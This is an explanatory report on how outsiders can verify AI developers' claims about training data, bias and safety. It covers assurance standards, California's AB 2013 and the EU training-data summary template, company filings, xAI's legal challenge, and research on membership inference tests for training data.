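# Third-party verification of AI developers' claims about training data, bias and safety

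## What it takes to check a developer's claim

In third-party verification, someone outside a company checks whether its published claims about its AI system are true. Developers publish claims about the data a model learned from, how often it errs and for whom, and what precautions they took before release. Customers, investors, insurers and policymakers rely on these claims but mostly cannot check them. Accountants, product testers and safety engineers have long done comparable work in other industries, and most of the vocabulary comes from them.

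People speak of assessing, evaluating, auditing and verifying AI more or less interchangeably. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, by Miranda Bogen, Matt O'Shaughnessy and Anna-Maria Gueorguieva (Center for Democracy and Technology, September 2026), therefore uses one umbrella term for all of it. The paper describes industry calls, state laws and federal proposals for outside assessment. Some would require independent audits of particular uses, some would let private bodies certify models, and some would have a government office approve systems before release.

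### One statement, five kinds of claim

Suppose a company sells a model that matches a selfie to the photograph on an identity card, and publishes this alongside it:

> We trained the model on two million licensed images. We used no customer data. The model's error rates are equal across demographic groups. We followed our safety policy before release.

The company is fictional. Its four sentences call for five sorts of evidence, because the opening sentence makes two claims at once.

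"Equal error rates" is a *behaviour claim*, meaning a claim about what the system does when someone runs it. A checker can test it without seeing any of the company's files, by giving the model pairs of photographs with known answers and counting the mistakes in each group. But a face matcher can reject the right person or accept the wrong one, and its rates may be equal across groups for one type of error but not the other. "Equal" also needs a margin, because measured rates can differ by chance. Suppose a model makes errors on 20 of 1,000 pairs in one group and 30 of 1,000 in another. If the true rates were the same, chance alone would still produce a gap at least that large roughly 15% of the time. With the same error rates over 10,000 pairs per group, the gap would be about 4.5 standard errors, and chance would be a very unlikely explanation. Two honest checkers could therefore disagree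 about the same model unless the type of error, the groups, the sample size and the tolerable gap are agreed beforehand.

"Trained on two million images" is an *inclusion claim*, a claim that particular data went into training. Checking it requires evidence that specific files were used in a specific training run. Training logs might provide that evidence, as might *membership inference*, a statistical test of whether a given item was in a model's training data. With either method, confirming that one image was used doesn't show whether any other image was.

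The word "licensed" adds an *origin claim*, about how the company obtained the images. A licensed photograph and a pirated copy can be identical, so no test on the model or the file can distinguish them. A verifier has to check contracts and payment records, and whether the seller had the rights to sell the images.

"No customer data" is a *completeness claim*, a claim that a list of training data leaves nothing out or that the developer did not use some kind of data. A single customer's selfie in the training set would refute it. Confirming it is much harder, because the checker has to know that the files they can see are the only ones that ever existed. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026), which proposes outside audits of the most capable AI systems, calls the general difficulty the "completeness problem" and counts it among the obstacles to the strictest audits it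 describes.

"We followed our safety policy" is a *practice claim*, about what people in an organisation did. Examining the model does little to verify it, so the checker needs release checklists, decision records and interviews with staff to compare the written policy with what people actually do. Even a true claim gives little assurance if the policy is weak. For example, a company's policy could require it only to think about safety before release. For this reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to hold companies to outside standards as well as to their own commitments.

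### Why the developer's word is not enough

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020), which grew out of a workshop in San Francisco in April 2019, was an early call for AI developers to make claims that can be checked. More than 80 organisations had by then published ethical principles for AI, but outsiders could seldom tell whether anyone kept to them. The paper defines verifiable claims as falsifiable statements whose likelihood can be judged from evidence and arguments. Its examples of what a developer might claim range from "We will adhere to the data usage protocols we have specified" to a broad promise to act in line with society's interests. It is hard to see what would falsify the broad promise, and the paper criticises developers' claims for often being too vague to assess from public information.

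One way of laying out such claims, borrowed from the nuclear, aviation and defence industries, separates *claims*, *arguments* and *evidence*. For the face matcher, the claim is that error rates are equal, and the evidence is the count of mistakes. The argument connects the two, for instance by holding that the test photographs resemble those customers will submit and that the tested model is the one the company ships. The argument can fail even when the evidence is sound. A developer can change how the product behaves by adjusting a filter or threshold around the model, without altering the model itself, and earlier test results may then no longer describe the product in use.

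The 2020 paper is now out of date as a guide to practice. It found no established techniques for auditing AI, and on third-party auditing it recommended only a task force to study how to conduct it and who should pay. Its reasons for wanting outside auditors have held up better, and the 2026 paper, which has the same lead author, explains them at greater length. First, a developer racing to release a product also judges whether the product is ready, and its safety staff may come under pressure to narrow their tests or sign off early. Second, companies have good reasons to withhold trade secrets, personal data and details that would help criminals, but a company that simply wants to avoid scrutiny can give the same reasons. An outsider bound to confidentiality can examine what the public cannot. Third, auditing takes expertise, and most readers could not interpret the raw material even if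 a developer published all of it.

None of this makes any particular statement false, and an outside check does not necessarily solve the problem. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that a badly designed scheme could overlook the harms that most affect people, or "do more to protect AI companies than people". The 2020 paper concedes that some important claims cannot be verified at all.

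### Who checks, and what to call the result

*Conformity assessment* (2020), published by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, defines the standard terms for checkers. A *first party* provides the thing being checked, like a developer testing its own face matcher. A *second party* has an interest in it as a user, like a bank testing the matcher before buying it. A *third party* is independent of the provider and has no interest in the thing as a user.

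Under these definitions, even an outside consultant counts as a first party when carrying out an internal audit on the developer's behalf and under its control. Regulators who enforce consumer-protection law are among the examples of second parties because they represent users. ISO/IEC warn against confusing these labels with the parties to a contract, so payment does not determine which label applies. An audit firm that a developer pays can be a third party if the developer does not control it, though that is a demanding condition.

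An *audit* is a systematic check of claims or conduct against stated criteria, ending in a reported conclusion. The organisation under audit is the *auditee*. The 2026 paper distinguishes verification, which checks whether a specific claim is true, from evaluation, which measures or describes a system's properties. An audit may combine the two. A laboratory that reports error rates of 2 and 3 per cent has evaluated the face matcher but has not yet verified the claim that the rates are "equal".

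A check produces an *attestation*, a signed statement of what the checker examined, how, and with what conclusion. The formal definition, which Gaia-X's *Attestation* reproduces from the ISO/IEC vocabulary, also covers statements by the provider. According to a note to the definition, the assurance in such a statement is not by itself a contractual or other legal guarantee. A company that attests to its own product makes a *declaration*. *Certification* is a third party's formal statement that a product, person or management system meets a standard. In *accreditation*, an accreditation body vouches for the competence and impartiality of the certifier or auditor.

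Companies often say that they have "certified" something themselves. The *U.S. Conformity Assessment System*, an undated guide on the StandardsPortal website, calls this a supplier's declaration, not a certification. It also gives the American rule of thumb that the greater the risk if a product falls short, the more independent the checker should be.

### What the checker saw, and how sure the conclusion is

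A checker with *black-box access* can only send inputs to a model and observe its outputs. A checker with *white-box access* can also inspect the weights (the numbers the model learned in training), the code and the training data. Some arrangements fall in between, such as letting the checker read a model's step-by-step reasoning. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, most outside evaluators of leading AI systems had only black-box access.

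For the face matcher, a checker with black-box access can test the error rates and might get a hint about whether a given image was in the training set. With white-box access, the checker can also get the list of training images. Neither kind of access is enough to check the licences or the safety policy, for which the checker needs to read the developer's records and talk to its staff.

Accountants also grade how strong a conclusion is. ISAE 3000, their international standard for checking statements other than past financial accounts, distinguishes two levels (Malaysian Institute of Accountants, *ISAE 3000 (Revised)*, 2022). For *reasonable assurance*, the checker reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to a level that is acceptably low but not zero, then gives a positive opinion such as "In our opinion, the entity has complied". For *limited assurance*, the checker accepts a greater risk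 and reports only that "nothing has come to our attention" to suggest otherwise. The checker may also examine fewer items and may rely on questioning staff and comparing figures, where reasonable assurance would involve testing the company's controls or consulting outside sources. Brundage and colleagues extend this scale to four "AI Assurance Levels".

To check a developer's claim that it trained on "no customer data", a limited-assurance engagement might consist of interviewing the data team and reading its inventory. A reasonable-assurance engagement might trace a sample of stored files back to their sources, test the software meant to keep customers' selfies out of the training store, and search for datasets missing from the inventory. A verifier can truthfully report that "nothing came to our attention" however little they searched. ISAE 3000 therefore requires a limited-assurance report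 to summarise the work done and warn that the assurance is "substantially lower" than a reasonable-assurance engagement would have given.

The standard also ranks evidence by reliability, though it allows exceptions. Evidence from outside the company ranks above evidence from inside, direct observation above inference, and a record made at the time above a later recollection. The checker must ask management to confirm in writing that it has handed over everything relevant it knows of. The checker needs this confirmation but can't rely on it alone. If the only support for a claim of "no customer data" is the chief executive's signature, the checker has no basis for a conclusion.

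A checker who cannot get the evidence can give a *qualified* conclusion, which holds "except for" the matter in question, can *disclaim* (state that no conclusion is possible), or can withdraw where the law allows. An *adverse* conclusion means that the claim is wrong in a way that matters. Omissions count as misstatements just as false figures do, so leaving a source out of a published list of training data can be a misstatement.

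### The parts of an attestation

A full attestation has eight parts, and ISAE 3000 calls for most of them. The idea of expiry comes from outside that standard. ISO/IEC added the word to their vocabulary in 2020, and the 2026 paper emphasizes the idea.

1. The claim, in the developer's own words or with a pointer to where readers can find them.
2. The criteria, meaning the yardstick the checker applied. For the face matcher these would name the type of error, the groups and the permitted gap. ISAE 3000 treats phrases such as "in substantial compliance" as inadequate, since they may mislead.
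3. Scope and period: which version of the model, which datasets, which months, and what the checker left out and why.
4. Access and procedures, or what the company let the checker see and what the checker then did.
5. The strength of assurance, limited or reasonable.
6. The conclusion, kept apart from recommendations and other remarks.
7. A signature and date, so that a named firm or person answers for the conclusion.
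8. An expiry, either a date or an event that ends the conclusion's validity, such as a new model version or a change to the safety settings.

The expiry of a verifier's conclusion matters more for AI than for annual accounts, because developers change their systems so often. An accountant working under ISAE 3000 has no duty to keep testing after signing the report. A conclusion about a process, such as whether a developer followed its safety policy, ordinarily covers only the period examined.

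A badge on a website has none of the eight parts. ISAE 3000 allows a checker to use a symbol only if a written report is readily available with it, for instance through a link.

Under the standard, a checker can also reach separate conclusions, with different levels of assurance, on different parts of a statement. A candid report on the face matcher might give reasonable assurance on the error rates of one version and limited assurance on the licences, and disclaim any conclusion on customer data because the company kept its older training runs closed. The company could then truthfully advertise the model as "independently audited", but a buyer who took those words to cover customer data would be mistaken.

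## Training-data statements required by California and the European Union

Since 1 January 2026, California has required developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. The European Union has a similar rule for *general-purpose AI models*, which have many uses and include the large language models behind chatbots. Developers must answer set questions, but neither law requires a third party to confirm their answers.

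### California's twelve items

California's AB 2013, now section 3111 of the state's Civil Code, requires a developer to post documentation about its training data on its own website before making a generative AI system, or a substantial modification of one, available to Californians. Retraining or fine-tuning can count as a substantial modification, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026). The law covers both free and paid systems released since 1 January 2022. It has no general exemption for small companies or for models whose weights anyone can download, but it does exempt systems that serve only security, systems that only operate aircraft, and defence systems available only to federal bodies.

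The core of the documentation is a "high-level summary" of the datasets, with twelve items. The developer must describe the datasets' sources or owners, how they serve the system's purpose, what types of data points they contain, and how many, for which a range is enough. It must also state when it collected the data and when it first used them. It can answer the other six items with little more than a yes or no. These cover whether the datasets include anything under copyright, trademark or patent, whether the developer bought or licensed them, whether they include personal information, whether they include aggregate consumer information, whether the developer cleaned or modified them, and whether it used synthetic data, meaning data that a program generated.

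A "yes" to the question about personal information is an inclusion claim, but a "no" is a completeness claim, as is a statement that the datasets are "entirely in the public domain". The answer about licences is an origin claim. None of the listed items requires developers to name individual works. Popular AI gives the example of an illustrator who wants to know whether xAI's chatbot Grok was trained on one of their drawings. The illustrator might find a source and a collection period to investigate, but the law doesn't require a searchable list of works.

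The law is vague partly because legislators loosened its requirements before passing it. According to *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the bill originally called for "a description" of the data. Opponents objected that this was technically unworkable and threatened trade secrets, so legislators changed the wording to "a high-level summary", allowed ranges for the number of data points and added exemptions.

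### The European template

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training content. They must use a template from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these models. According to the Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), the summary is meant to help copyright holders and others enforce their rights while protecting trade secrets. It must cover every stage of training, and providers of open-source models must publish one too.

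How much a provider must reveal depends on where the data came from. It must name large public datasets. It can say very little about data under commercial licence, since the rights holders already know about the deal. It must name other private datasets only if the public already knows of them, and can describe the rest in general terms. For data from the provider's own users, the Commission requires only "minimal information". Providers report dataset sizes in broad bands. For text, these are under 1 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), 1 billion to 10 trillion, and over 10 trillion, according to Maynard's *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal*.

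The rule on scraped websites is stricter. A provider must rank the internet domains it scraped by the amount of content it took, then list the top 10 per cent. Small and medium-sized companies list the top 5 per cent or the top 1,000 domains. A large provider that scraped 2 million domains would name 200,000. An illustrator's portfolio site with a few hundred pictures would probably not be listed, so its absence is not evidence that the provider did not scrape it.

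Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion*, reported that the rule did not make clear whether providers should rank text, images and video separately or together, or how they should measure size. If a provider ranked everything together by file size, video sites could crowd most text sites off the list. The Commission recommends, but does not require, that providers answer rights holders who ask about domains that are not on the list.

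The duty took effect on 2 August 2025. Providers of models already on the EU market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, found only five summaries as of 12 January 2026, none of them from a major provider. Shortly before fines became possible, Maynard found summaries for eleven models from seven providers, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Anthropic, Mistral and xAI had not used the template. Maynard attributes most of the gaps to the 2027 deadline for older models, but that doesn't obviously explain the lack of a summary for Anthropic's Fable 5, which was released in June 2026. There is no official register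 of summaries, so Maynard had to search company websites and model repositories.

### What three companies filed in California

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic posted statements under AB 2013. Shen and colleagues quote from OpenAI's and Google's. In *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?*, the writer Tyler Johnston compares Anthropic's statement with the statute item by item. The table takes three lines from each company's statement.

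| Developer | What the company states | Kind of claim | Could a reader show it false? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | It uses "a variety of data sources, including publicly available data" | Inclusion | Hardly. "Including" leaves the list open, so an unnamed source would not contradict it. |
| OpenAI | "We also develop our systems using synthetic data" | Inclusion | No. The answer is definite, but a reader would need the company's records to refute it. |
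| OpenAI | It takes steps to "reduce the amount of personal information in our training datasets" | Practice | No. Without before-and-after figures, a tiny reduction is enough to make it true. |
| Google | Datasets "may include or reference material that is subject to copyright" | Inclusion in form only | No. It is true whether or not they do. |
| Google | It uses such datasets "under applicable licenses or pursuant to law" | Origin | Only with a court's help. An author can know that they granted no licence, but a judge would have to decide the rest. |
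| Google | "Some of the datasets also include aggregate consumer information and/or personal information" | Inclusion | No. "And/or" also merges two questions that the statute keeps apart. |
| Anthropic | Its datasets comprise "billions of tokens of text data, images, and multimedia content" | Completeness, since it describes a total | Doubtful. A reader could more easily show that it misleads. |
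| Anthropic | Datasets "may include aggregate consumer information to the extent such information is present" | None | No. It is true by definition. |
| Anthropic | Collection dates for public data "can be found in the relevant model's model or system card" | A claim about another document | Yes, by opening the card. Johnston found no such dates in the card for Claude Opus 4.7. |

A reader can confirm or refute only the last of the nine lines from public documents. Two others cannot be false because they use the wording "may include". The statute requires developers to state *whether* their datasets include copyrighted material or consumer information, and that wording does not meet the requirement.

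Johnston thinks "billions of tokens" is too low by four to six orders of magnitude, and points out that Meta trained its 2024 model Llama 3 on 15 trillion. That is 15,000 times a billion, which supports the lower end of Johnston's range. Anthropic could reply that 15 trillion is still a number of billions, but the phrase would give most readers the wrong idea of the scale.

Johnston's more serious complaint is that Anthropic's AB 2013 filing leaves things out. The sources it describes are essentially web scraping and commercial arrangements with third parties. In 2024 the company hired an executive to obtain "all the books in the world" for scanning, and litigation later exposed its use of pirated book collections, but the filing specifically mentions neither. Anthropic could perhaps argue that buying a book is a commercial arrangement, but that hardly covers a pirated one. Even so, both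 Johnston and Shen and colleagues rate Anthropic's filing as the most detailed they looked at.

Providers can hedge less with "may" on the European form, because they have to tick yes or no for each type of source. In Maynard's dataset, OpenAI and Meta tick "yes" for training on user data, while the makers of three open models, Apertus, Bielik and SmolLM3, tick "no". That "no" is a proper completeness claim, but outsiders have no way to look for a counterexample, and Maynard stresses that nobody audits the answers. The size bands are less useful, because SmolLM3, with only 3 billion parameters, falls in the same top band for text as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

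### Five levels of disclosure

Shen and colleagues sort training-data disclosures into five levels by what the developer hands over. The first two levels are descriptions of the data, and the other three give some form of access to it.

- Level 1a, dataset information: what the data contain, how much there is, what kinds of source they came from, and how the developer processed them.
- Level 1b, supply-chain information: how the developer got the data, including vendors, licences, contracts, consent, and the pay of the people who labelled them.
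- Level 2a, membership access: anyone with access can submit a document, such as a book or web page, and get a yes or no on whether it is in the dataset.
- Level 2b, subset access: the developer releases part of the data, for instance some samples from each phase of training.
- Level 2c, full data access: the developer makes available the entire dataset for one or more stages of training, validation or testing.

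AB 2013 requires only level 1 disclosure. The European template also mainly requires descriptions, although its domain list is fairly detailed. Shen and colleagues found no policy that mandates membership access. The closest is the Commission's recommendation that providers answer questions about unlisted domains, but answering is voluntary and the answers concern whole websites.

Shen and colleagues describe a "specification gap" between the goals of these laws and the disclosures they require. For example, someone who wants to know whether a model learned from their personal data needs a level 2a disclosure, because a level 1 description won't tell them. An auditor who wants to know whether the data represent a population needs a large random sample or the full dataset. Even a perfectly representative dataset wouldn't guarantee an unbiased model, and it isn't necessary for one, because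 developers can correct for skewed data during training. For a buyer who mainly worries about bias, a test of the model's behaviour may be more useful than a disclosure at any of the five levels.

If a company answers "no" to a membership query, which asks whether a particular item is in the training data, that answer is only another claim from the company. Someone still has to check it against the actual training data.

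### Did the developer use what it listed, and did it list what it used?

Shen and colleagues judge whether a disclosure is correct by its *precision* (whether the developer used the data it disclosed) and its *recall* (whether it disclosed all the data it used). Checking an inclusion claim requires testing only precision, while checking a completeness claim depends on recall.

Suppose a developer lists 200 datasets but trained on only 190 of them. Precision is 190 out of 200, or 95 per cent. If the developer trained on 1,000 datasets in total, recall is 190 out of 1,000, or 19 per cent. A checker can estimate precision by testing each listed dataset for evidence of use, perhaps with membership inference. But the checker cannot learn the total of 1,000 from the listed datasets. If the developer had trained on 10,000 datasets, recall would fall to 1.9 per cent, even though every test on the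 200 would give the same result.

To find a gap in a developer's list of training data, a checker has to suspect a particular item and test for it. A novelist can do this with their own novel, but the method doesn't work for a private dataset the checker has never heard of. Full data access helps less than its name suggests, because the developer decides which data to include.

A copyright case against Meta provides an example of an argument about recall. According to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*, the plaintiffs complained in September 2026 that Meta had disclosed only nine magazine issues, spread over 17 years, as training material for its AI. Arguing from plausibility, the judge told Meta's lawyer that the likelihood of so short a list "seems rather fanciful to me".

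It can also be hard to define what counts as being "in" the training data. Shen and colleagues mention a lawsuit in which the court let copyright owners inspect OpenAI's training data. They warn that an inspector without technical training might search for exact strings of words and so miss a paraphrase or a translation. An inspector also can't conclude that a developer trained on a passage just because the model recites it. Earlier experiments by Liu and others found that a language model can reproduce a passage even when none of its word sequences were in the training data, by assembling the text from fragments.

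### Food labels and the problem of enforcement

Advocates of these laws often compare them to nutrition labels. Shen and colleagues found that American food labels have worked poorly. In 1994 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) randomly sampled food products and found that 48 per cent misstated their vitamin A and C content. The FDA and the Department of Agriculture, which share responsibility for food labels, both later stopped random sampling. From 1998 to 2008 the FDA obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels, in a market with hundreds of thousands of claims.

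That left much of the policing to companies. The juice maker POM Wonderful successfully sued Coca-Cola over its pomegranate claims, while a federal agency was investigating POM's own claims about preventing disease. The 48 per cent figure is more than thirty years old and concerns two vitamins, so it can't be used to estimate how many AI companies misstate their data. If anything, AI disclosures are harder to check, because a laboratory can measure the vitamin C in juice but can't use a chatbot to measure what share of its training data came from pirated books.

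A statement that training data "may include copyrighted material" protects the developer if the material is there and does the developer almost no harm if it isn't. Food companies had a similar incentive when American rules required sellers to declare sesame as an allergen. More products then listed sesame, because over-reporting it was less risky for companies than leaving it out.

AB 2013 has weaker enforcement provisions than the food laws. It names no agency to enforce it, doesn't provide for audits and sets no penalty. It would probably be enforced through California's Unfair Competition Law, under which the state's attorney general can seek up to $2,500 per violation. Private parties can sue too, but only if they lost money because of the missing disclosure itself, so a novelist would need to show more than that a developer trained on their book. They can win only an injunction or restitution.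 The state's Justice Department has asked for money to monitor and enforce the law, according to Popular AI.

A developer that admits using particular copyrighted books gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue over them, and copyright damages could far exceed a $2,500 penalty for not disclosing. Shen and colleagues conclude that a developer may rationally prefer to break the disclosure law.

The European fines are large enough to change that calculation, but the AI Office's checks will be limited. Under the Commission's notice, the Office can check whether a provider has filled in the template correctly and request corrections. It will not go through the training data work by work or check whether a provider used specific content. The Office can therefore act on a missing domain list, but it will not investigate a novelist's claim that a provider used their book without admitting it. Providers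 remain responsible for collecting data lawfully under copyright and data-protection law, and the Commission encourages mediation or other legal remedies when they and rights holders disagree.

### xAI's challenge to the California law

On 29 December 2025 xAI sued to stop California from enforcing AB 2013. The next day it posted a short summary of its training data, which it said revealed no trade secrets. In *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), xAI argues that developers spend heavily on finding good data, "particularly from sources their competitors are not using", and that publishing details of those sources would give rivals a "roadmap". It also argues that consumers care how a model performs and would gain little from the disclosures.

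xAI makes three constitutional objections on this basis. First, forced disclosure takes its trade secrets without compensation. Second, the law compels it to speak. Third, the law is too vague, because a developer can't tell which datasets it covers or how much detail is enough.

Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law on 4 March 2026, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026). The judge accepted that datasets might be trade secrets, but found that xAI had argued in generalities and had not alleged that its own datasets or cleaning methods were distinctive. On the speech claim, xAI wanted *strict scrutiny*, under which a state must show a compelling interest and a rule closely fitted to it. The judge thought the summaries were probably commercial speech, which meant a milder test. xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning on this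 point, but an injunction requires a likelihood. The judge also thought it too early to call the law vague, and observed that xAI used the word "dataset" throughout its own complaint without difficulty.

California replies that the summaries are factual information about a product, like many other disclosures, and that xAI has not identified any secret it would have to publish. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit supporting the state, likens them to "an ingredient label" and points out that developers need not hand over datasets or source code. This defence relies on the law requiring little detail, which also means that readers can verify little of what developers post. An outside examiner could check further details confidentially, which would avoid xAI's trade-secret objection that rivals would read them, but AB 2013 makes no provision for this.

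xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard the case on 18 November 2026. Popular AI reports that Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The court had not ruled by 28 November. The appeal concerns only whether xAI should get temporary relief, and developers must go on posting their summaries in the meantime.

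## Testing a model from outside for its training data

A novelist who doubts a developer's training-data summary can sometimes look for evidence in the model itself. Training adjusts a language model to assign higher probability to the text it learns from, which can leave a measurable trace that membership inference looks for. Items in the training data are called *members*, and all others are *non-members*.

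Researchers call these tests "attacks" because they first studied them as a threat to privacy. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) tried them on classifiers built with commercial services from companies such as Google and Amazon. One of its datasets held hospital discharge records, and a person's presence in such data can reveal something private. Copyright owners have since used the same tests to check inclusion claims or make their own.

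### Loss, thresholds and error rates

A language model gives a probability to every token that could come next. Its *loss* on a passage is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities it gave to the passage's actual tokens. The loss is 0.69 if the model gave each of those tokens a probability of one half, and 2.30 if it gave each one tenth. The simplest attack measures the loss on a suspect passage and classifies the passage as a member of the training data if the loss is below a threshold.

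Suppose a checker tries this on ten passages whose status is already known. The five members have losses of 2.0, 2.3, 2.6, 2.9 and 3.3, and the five non-members have losses of 2.5, 2.8, 3.0, 3.2 and 3.5. If the test flags passages with a loss below 2.7, it flags three of the five members, a *true-positive rate* of 60 per cent, and wrongly flags one of the five non-members, a *false-positive rate* of 20 per cent. Lowering the threshold to 2.4 removes the false positive, but the test finds only two members.

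The *AUC* (area under the curve) summarises performance over all possible thresholds. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen member has a lower loss than a randomly chosen non-member. Here the member has the lower loss in 18 of the 25 possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.72. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. A test with a respectable AUC can still be useless for accusing anyone, so researchers often also report how many members a test finds when they hold false positives to 1 per cent.

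Loss also depends on how predictable a text is. A standard legal disclaimer has a low loss in almost any model, and an experimental poem may have a high loss even in a model trained on it. Some attacks correct for this by subtracting the text's loss in a second, *reference* model, ideally one trained in the same way but without that text. Others divide the loss by the text's compressed size, or look only at the least probable tokens. All of these attacks need the model's probabilities, which are available for models with downloadable weights and through some programming interfaces, but not in a chatbot's ordinary replies.

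### Why early successes did not hold up

The Pythia models suit this research because both the models and their training text, a collection called the Pile, are public. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) ran five attacks on Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters. They took members from the Pile's training portion and non-members from its held-out test portion. No attack reached an AUC of 0.6 on any source except GitHub code, where the best scored about 0.72.

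The researchers suggest two reasons. Developers usually train a model on a huge body of text only about once, so each document leaves little trace. Members and non-members are also hard to tell apart because their text overlaps. In the Wikipedia passages that counted as non-members, on average 32.5 per cent of the seven-word sequences appeared in the training data. Tests can also miss near-copies of training text. When the researchers replaced a single token in a training passage with a random one, a loss threshold that flagged 10 per cent of non-members flagged none of the altered passages. The test could likewise miss a lightly edited copy of a novelist's chapter.

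Earlier papers had reported AUCs above 0.7. Duan and colleagues got a similar figure by changing only the comparison set. They kept Wikipedia articles from before March 2020 as members but used articles created from August 2023 onwards as non-members. The AUC of their best attack on the largest model rose from 0.579 to 0.796. Much of the attack's apparent success probably came from differences between older and newer articles.

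*Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) tested ways of guessing which texts were in a model's training data without using the model. The popular benchmark WikiMIA takes its members, the passages treated as training data, from Wikipedia pages about events before 2017, and its non-members from pages about events after the start of 2023. At a false-positive rate of 5 per cent, the best published attack identified 43.2 per cent of the members. Checking only whether the latest date in a passage fell before 2023 identified 52.3 per cent, and a classifier based only on which words appeared identified 94.7 per cent.

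Such "blind" tests beat the best published attack on all eight datasets that Das and colleagues tried, though sometimes narrowly. Even a one-month difference in posting dates left clues. Scientific papers posted in March 2023 were about 25 times as likely as those posted in February to contain "GPT-4" or a label used for a March conference deadline. The attacks may still extract some information from a model, but success on these benchmarks can't show that they do.

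A cleaner comparison is between text a model has already processed partway through training and text it has not yet reached. Developers shuffle their data, so the two groups should be similar. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied this comparison to Pythia and first confirmed that blind classifiers could not separate the groups. It then tested six published attacks on five models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. The AUCs lay between 0.487 and 0.513, and none was significantly above 0.5.

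### Stronger attacks

The attacks in these studies used little compute, so they might have failed because of their design. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested this possibility in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* using LiRA, a method that needs much more compute. LiRA trains many reference models, some with a given passage and some without, and records each group's losses on that passage. It then compares the target model's loss with both groups to see which it fits better.

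The researchers trained more than 4,000 models, with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters, and used 128 reference models per attack. LiRA clearly beat guessing, but when they trained the target in the usual way, with one pass through a standard amount of data for its size, the AUC never reached 0.7, and for the largest model it was 0.553. A model trained with two passes through half the data was easier to attack (AUC 0.744) than one trained with a single pass through all of it (0.620). Few outside checkers could afford to train even one copy of a leading commercial model, let alone 128 to use as reference models.

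In the most informative experiment so far, from October 2026, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*) worked with OLMo 2 1B, a small model whose maker, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes its data and training recipe. They prepared 7,814 pairs of documents, nearly all real text, matched by source, length and difficulty, and chose one document from each pair at random to go into the training data. They then re-ran the last 50 billion tokens of the model's main training with the chosen documents inserted. The institute's own model, trained on the same data in the same order but without the insertions, served as an almost ideal reference model, better than any a real checker would have.

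The main results cover 4,832 pairs in which the model had not been trained on either document before and the researchers inserted one of them into the training data once. The inserted document gained more probability than its partner in 85.4 per cent of these pairs, and the AUC was 0.767. At a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, though, the test detected only 3.8 per cent of the inserted documents. A refined version that allowed for noise in each document's score detected 8.8 per cent. Without a reference model, no attack had an AUC above 0.566.

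The average effect was clear but smaller than its variation between documents. With a separate threshold for each type of document, the basic test found 52 per cent of posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange but only 5.5 per cent of scientific papers. The test found more of the papers that were inserted repeatedly, rising from 14 per cent of those inserted twice to 41 per cent of those inserted four times and 79 per cent of those inserted eight times, although each of these groups contained only about 100 pairs. Later training to turn the model into a chat assistant left 89 per cent of the average effect in place.

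How useful a positive result is also depends on how common members are among the documents tested. If half of them are members, a document that the basic test flags has a 79 per cent chance of being one. If only 1 in 500 is a member, more than 99 per cent of flagged documents are false alarms. An author who tests one book after a tip-off can therefore trust a positive result much more than a company that scans its whole archive can.

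### Testing a whole collection

*Dataset inference* tests whether a developer trained on a collection, such as a newspaper's archive, rather than on a single article. Small shifts that prove nothing about one document can add up to evidence about the collection. Banaei and colleagues estimate that, with their near-ideal reference model, 13 matched pairs would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting that a collection was in the training data, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. With an earlier published version of the same model as the reference, the test would need 87 pairs.

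The test also needs a fair comparison set. Training the model on some papers from the repository arXiv also made other arXiv papers, which the researchers had never inserted, more probable. This spillover raised average log-probability per token by 0.0421, compared with 0.0232 for inserting a paper. When the researchers compared 13 of the papers they had left out with StackExchange posts, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data in more than 99.9 per cent of trials. A larger collection would not have fixed this, because the error ran in the same direction for every paper.

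### The missing comparison

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that the comparison problem prevents these attacks from proving that a commercial model was trained on ordinary data. For example, a newspaper might tell a court that a model's loss on one of its articles is suspiciously low. The judge would need to know how often the loss would be that low if the developer had *not* trained on the article. Measuring this false-positive rate directly would mean retraining the model many times without the article. The newspaper doesn't know what else was in the training data or exactly how the developer trained the model, and it couldn't pay for the runs even if it did.

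One of several substitutes researchers have tried is to test articles published after the developer stopped collecting data, but those differ in date and subject from earlier ones. Choosing articles from just before and just after that cutoff reduces the difference but limits the test to a narrow period. The developer may also have last scraped the newspaper a year before the cutoff, in which case none of the tested articles would be in the training data, even if thousands of older ones were.

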